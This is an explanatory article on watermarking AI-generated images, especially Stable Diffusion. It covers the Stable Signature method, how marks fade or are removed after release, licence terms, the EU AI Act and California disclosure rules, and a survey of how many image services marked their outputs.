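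The researchers first train two neural networks together. One hides random messages in ordinary pictures, and the other, the reader, learns to recover them. The training program damages the pictures before they reach the reader, for instance by cropping or compressing them, so that the reader learns to handle such edits. The researchers then discard the hiding network, keep the reader and correct a bias in it. On unmarked photographs, its output bits leaned towards certain values and tended to change together, which would have made any calculation of false alarms unreliable.

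Next they pick a fixed signature of 48 bits and retrain a copy of the decoder to produce it. For each training picture:

1. The model's encoder compresses the picture.
2. The original decoder and the copy each turn the compressed version back into a picture.
3. The reader, which no longer changes, extracts 48 values from the copy's picture.
4. The program adjusts the copy's weights to reduce two penalties, one for wrong bits and one for visible differences between the two pictures.

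In symbols, the program minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_m + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

where the penalty for wrong bits is

$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\sum_{k=1}^{48}\Big[m_k \log \sigma(m'_k) + (1-m_k)\log\big(1-\sigma(m'_k)\big)\Big]$$

Here $m_k$ is a bit of the signature, $m'_k$ is the reader's raw output for that bit, and $\sigma$ converts the output into a probability that the bit is 1. The penalty is small when the reader assigns a high probability to the correct value of every bit. The other term, $\mathcal{L}_i$, measures the difference a person would see between the copy's picture and the original decoder's. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.2 by default. A larger value keeps the pictures closer to the originals but makes the mark less robust.

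This retraining uses fewer than 500 pictures and takes about a minute on one graphics card, so a company that could afford to train Stable Diffusion could have afforded this too.

To check a picture, software counts matching bits, as it does for SDXL's mark. The researchers set the threshold so that about one unmarked picture in a billion would be mistaken for a marked one. If the bits behave like coin tosses, that requires at least 44 matches. The method detected the mark in 99% of unedited pictures, 84% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and JPEG-compressed. In the same study, bits hidden by dwtDct were close to random after such edits.

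The one-in-a-billion rate comes from the binomial formula because such errors are too rare to count directly. The researchers also ran these tests on Meta's own model, which has the same general design as Stable Diffusion.

The software that reads the mark has to stay private, because someone who has it can erase the mark with less damage to the picture, or add the signature to a real photograph. A viewer would therefore have to ask the developer, or a platform the developer trusted, to check a picture. This is a drawback compared with 2022, when anyone could run the CompVis detection script.

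A company can also give each customer a decoder with a different signature. The researchers estimate that this would identify the right customer among 100,000 for 98% of unedited pictures. But in an ordinary open release everyone downloads the same file, so the signature could identify the model but not the user.

### What happens to the mark after release

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, removed the mark by fine-tuning the model further, while preserving image quality. People can also weaken a mark unintentionally. Many users adapt image models with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs little computing power and teaches a model a new style or subject from a small set of pictures.

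In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested how well a 64-bit mark survives fine-tuning. They had trained the mark into the part of a diffusion model that generates the compressed picture, before the decoder. Before fine-tuning, the detector recovered 99.5% of the bits from unedited pictures. They then fine-tuned the model on 50 unmarked pictures. After 2,500 steps, the share had dropped to 82% with gentle settings and 70% with more aggressive ones.

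At 70%, about 45 of the 64 bits match. If the bits read from unmarked pictures behaved like coin tosses, about one picture in 1,300 would match at least that well by chance. A platform that checks millions of uploads a day could not act on such weak evidence.

A mark in the decoder survives this kind of fine-tuning because LoRA normally doesn't change the decoder, but a user can replace the whole decoder. Fernandez and colleagues had noted that a developer need not publish the unmarked original, but the developers of Stable Diffusion had already published theirs in August 2022. Decoders are also easy to exchange, as Stability AI showed when it offered SDXL with an older one. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore recommend putting the mark in the image-composing part when an unmarked decoder is already public, even though fine-tuning can wear it away there. They tested models that draw objects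 from a fixed list of categories, so their exact figures may not apply to Stable Diffusion.

Research on text models has found the same fading. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), a detector set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text still caught 70% of marked text after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500 steps. The best competing methods caught 48% and 23% at the same points. In *OpenStamp* (2026), every mark tested weakened as fine-tuning went on, though some weakened less than others.

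People who adapt models could add a mark again afterwards. Zhang and Zeng (2026) say in *MSAT-LDM* that earlier methods need costly retraining for each new community model, and they propose a small add-on that people can fit to many versions of Stable Diffusion. But the add-on leaves the original decoder intact, so someone who doesn't want the mark could presumably leave it out.

According to *MarkDiffusion* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the dominant approach in current research adds a signal while the model generates the picture, without retraining. Methods of this kind, such as Tree-Ring, don't put the mark in the weights, so people who write their own software for a downloaded model can leave them out.

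Even a permanent mark would apply only to new models. Anyone who has Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a hard drive can keep using it, and many people still want the old versions. In 2025, Rijsbosch and colleagues picked out the five most downloaded image models on Hugging Face that people could try on the site, and three of them were Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. A developer who marks a new model has to make it good enough that people give up the unmarked one, and the visible dots in SDXL suggest that users have little patience for a mark that spoils the picture.

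### What a licence could require

A licence can require people to keep a watermark they are technically able to remove. One forum user said SDXL's licence did this, but the claim is unconfirmed. Hugging Face lets users disable the watermark, which counts against the claim.

The version 1 licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, restricts harmful uses, such as spreading false information to hurt someone, and has no clause about watermarks. Whether a picture is watermarked therefore doesn't determine whether its maker has complied with the licence. A clause about keeping the watermark would have little effect on the current models, because Stability AI's public code for Stable Diffusion 3.5 appears not to add one.

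If the licence had included such a clause in 2022, Stability AI would have had to find an unmarked picture and show that it came from Stable Diffusion, even though the easiest evidence of that, the watermark, was missing. It would also have had to rule out that a website had destroyed the watermark by shrinking the file. Finally, it would have needed the name of the person who made the picture and a reason to spend money on suing them.

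Enforcement is more realistic against companies that build apps on a model, because they can be identified and located, and they could lose customers. Rijsbosch and colleagues see licence terms as one way for model developers to make such companies keep a mark, but note that some companies may ignore existing terms that require them to credit the developer.

### The European Union's marking rule

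Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The method must be effective, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026, and older ones had until 2 December. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that providers need not mark content that was in circulation before August.

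The European Commission finalised a code of practice on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the law, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*. Fines for breaking the marking rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Cost alone doesn't excuse a provider, though Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that authorities may consider it when judging what is proportionate.

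Rijsbosch and colleagues read Article 50 as covering only systems, not models, and they say a model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. On that reading, a developer that published only the weights would have no duty to mark anything. A company that offered the same model through a website would have to mark every picture, and so would a company that fine-tuned the model and offered it under its own name.

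This article does not exempt free software, so the maker of a free program with a built-in image model could owe the same duty as a large company. ComfyUI is a harder case because users typically install the interface and then choose which weights to load.

Private users have no duty to mark their pictures or keep an existing mark. A separate paragraph of the article requires businesses and other organisations that use a system to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial.

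Rijsbosch and colleagues object that this arrangement puts most of the work on small app makers, when a few developers supply most of the models. They suggest treating a ready-to-use API as a system in its own right, so that the company behind the model would have to mark the pictures. Stability AI says it already marks pictures made through its API, so for Stable Diffusion the main effect would be to make that marking a legal duty.

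### California's rules for services and hosting sites

The United States has no federal marking requirement, as CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp* notes, but several states have acted. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) applies to generative AI services with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), these services have had to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free public detection tool.

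The Act also uses licences to reach people who adapt a system. A covered company that licenses its system must require licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence. Public authorities can then take a licensee who keeps using the system to court, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Each violation of the Act carries a $5,000 penalty.

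This could in principle affect someone who downloads a model and strips out the mark, but the developer has to find out first. A company whose models have millions of downloads will rarely know what any one user did.

A 2025 amendment, *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, goes further than the EU's rule by covering sites that offer models for download. From 1 January 2027, such a site may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that does not add the disclosures the Act requires. According to Mayer Brown (2025), these are the same disclosures that large services must provide, a hidden one and an optional visible one.

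It is unclear how this rule applies to Stable Diffusion. The old weights add no disclosure by themselves, so on a strict reading Hugging Face would have to stop offering them in California. On a narrower reading, the rule concerns only systems whose makers are large enough for the Act to cover. The meaning of "knowingly" could also be disputed, although a site could hardly claim ignorance about models this well known. Even the strict reading would not affect copies that people already have.

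| Who | EU, Article 50(2) | California |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that publishes only weights | Probably no marking duty | Depends on whether its system passes a million monthly users |
| Company that runs an image service | Must mark outputs | Same duty above the user threshold, plus a free detection tool |
| Someone who adapts a model and offers it as a service | Must mark outputs | Must keep the marking ability if the licence comes from a covered company |
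| Site that hosts weights | No separate duty; unclear if it also runs the model | From 2027, may not knowingly offer systems without disclosures |
| Private user | No duty | No general duty; a revoked licence could matter |

### How many services marked their pictures before the law applied

Rijsbosch and colleagues surveyed 50 image generators before these duties began, providing a baseline. They chose services from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and added popular models and apps on Hugging Face. They gave most services the same two prompts, "A PhD student" and a request for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they checked the image files for metadata, C2PA data and known watermarks, and read each service's documentation.

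They found some machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 services, or 38%. Twelve used metadata, and only five of those used C2PA. Five of the 19 services marked only some pictures, so 14 marked consistently.

| Type of service | Tested | With some machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Companies running their own models | 10 | 8 |
| Services using another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
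| Services that do not name the model they use | 15 | 3 |

Companies that ran their own models used marks far more often than the other 40 services, of which only 11 had any mark. The simpler explanation, which fits the survey, is that nobody involved had a reason to add a mark, though some services may have removed one on purpose.

*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026), the published version of the study, reports that visible labels were even rarer, appearing in 18% of services. Five of the nine services that had one let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription.

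The researchers may have missed watermarks that companies keep secret, and some metadata may have been lost because they could not always download the original file. They also chose popular services rather than a random sample. Still, these errors would have to be large to turn 38% into a majority.

### The case for and against optional marks

An optional mark works on people who have no reason to remove it. Someone who makes a birthday card with a popular app will probably keep whatever the app adds. If a friend posts the card online, the platform can label it automatically, and a company collecting training data can leave it out. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that defaults matter most at the top of the supply chain. App makers currently have to do the work of adding marks themselves. If the few developers behind the popular models built in marks that were hard to bypass, app makers would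 have to work to remove them.

Rijsbosch and colleagues concede that it will be extremely difficult to protect society from people determined to deceive, particularly as models get small enough to run at home.

Suppose a viewer is checking a set of 100 photographs and 100 AI images, and 40 of the AI images carry a readable mark. A marked picture is almost certainly AI-made. Of the 160 unmarked pictures, 60 are AI-made, so the chance that an unmarked picture is artificial falls only modestly, from 50% to 37.5%. If all 100 AI images come from people who removed the mark, the chance stays at 50%, and a viewer who takes the missing mark as evidence that a picture is real is worse off than one who never checked.

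*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), warns of attacks that make real pictures look synthetic, as well as the reverse. A politician could use a forged AI mark to dismiss a genuine photograph. As marking spreads, people may also start to distrust genuine pictures that carry no provenance data. The study recommends that developers of public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results. Such a tool would usually show no result for pictures made with downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion.
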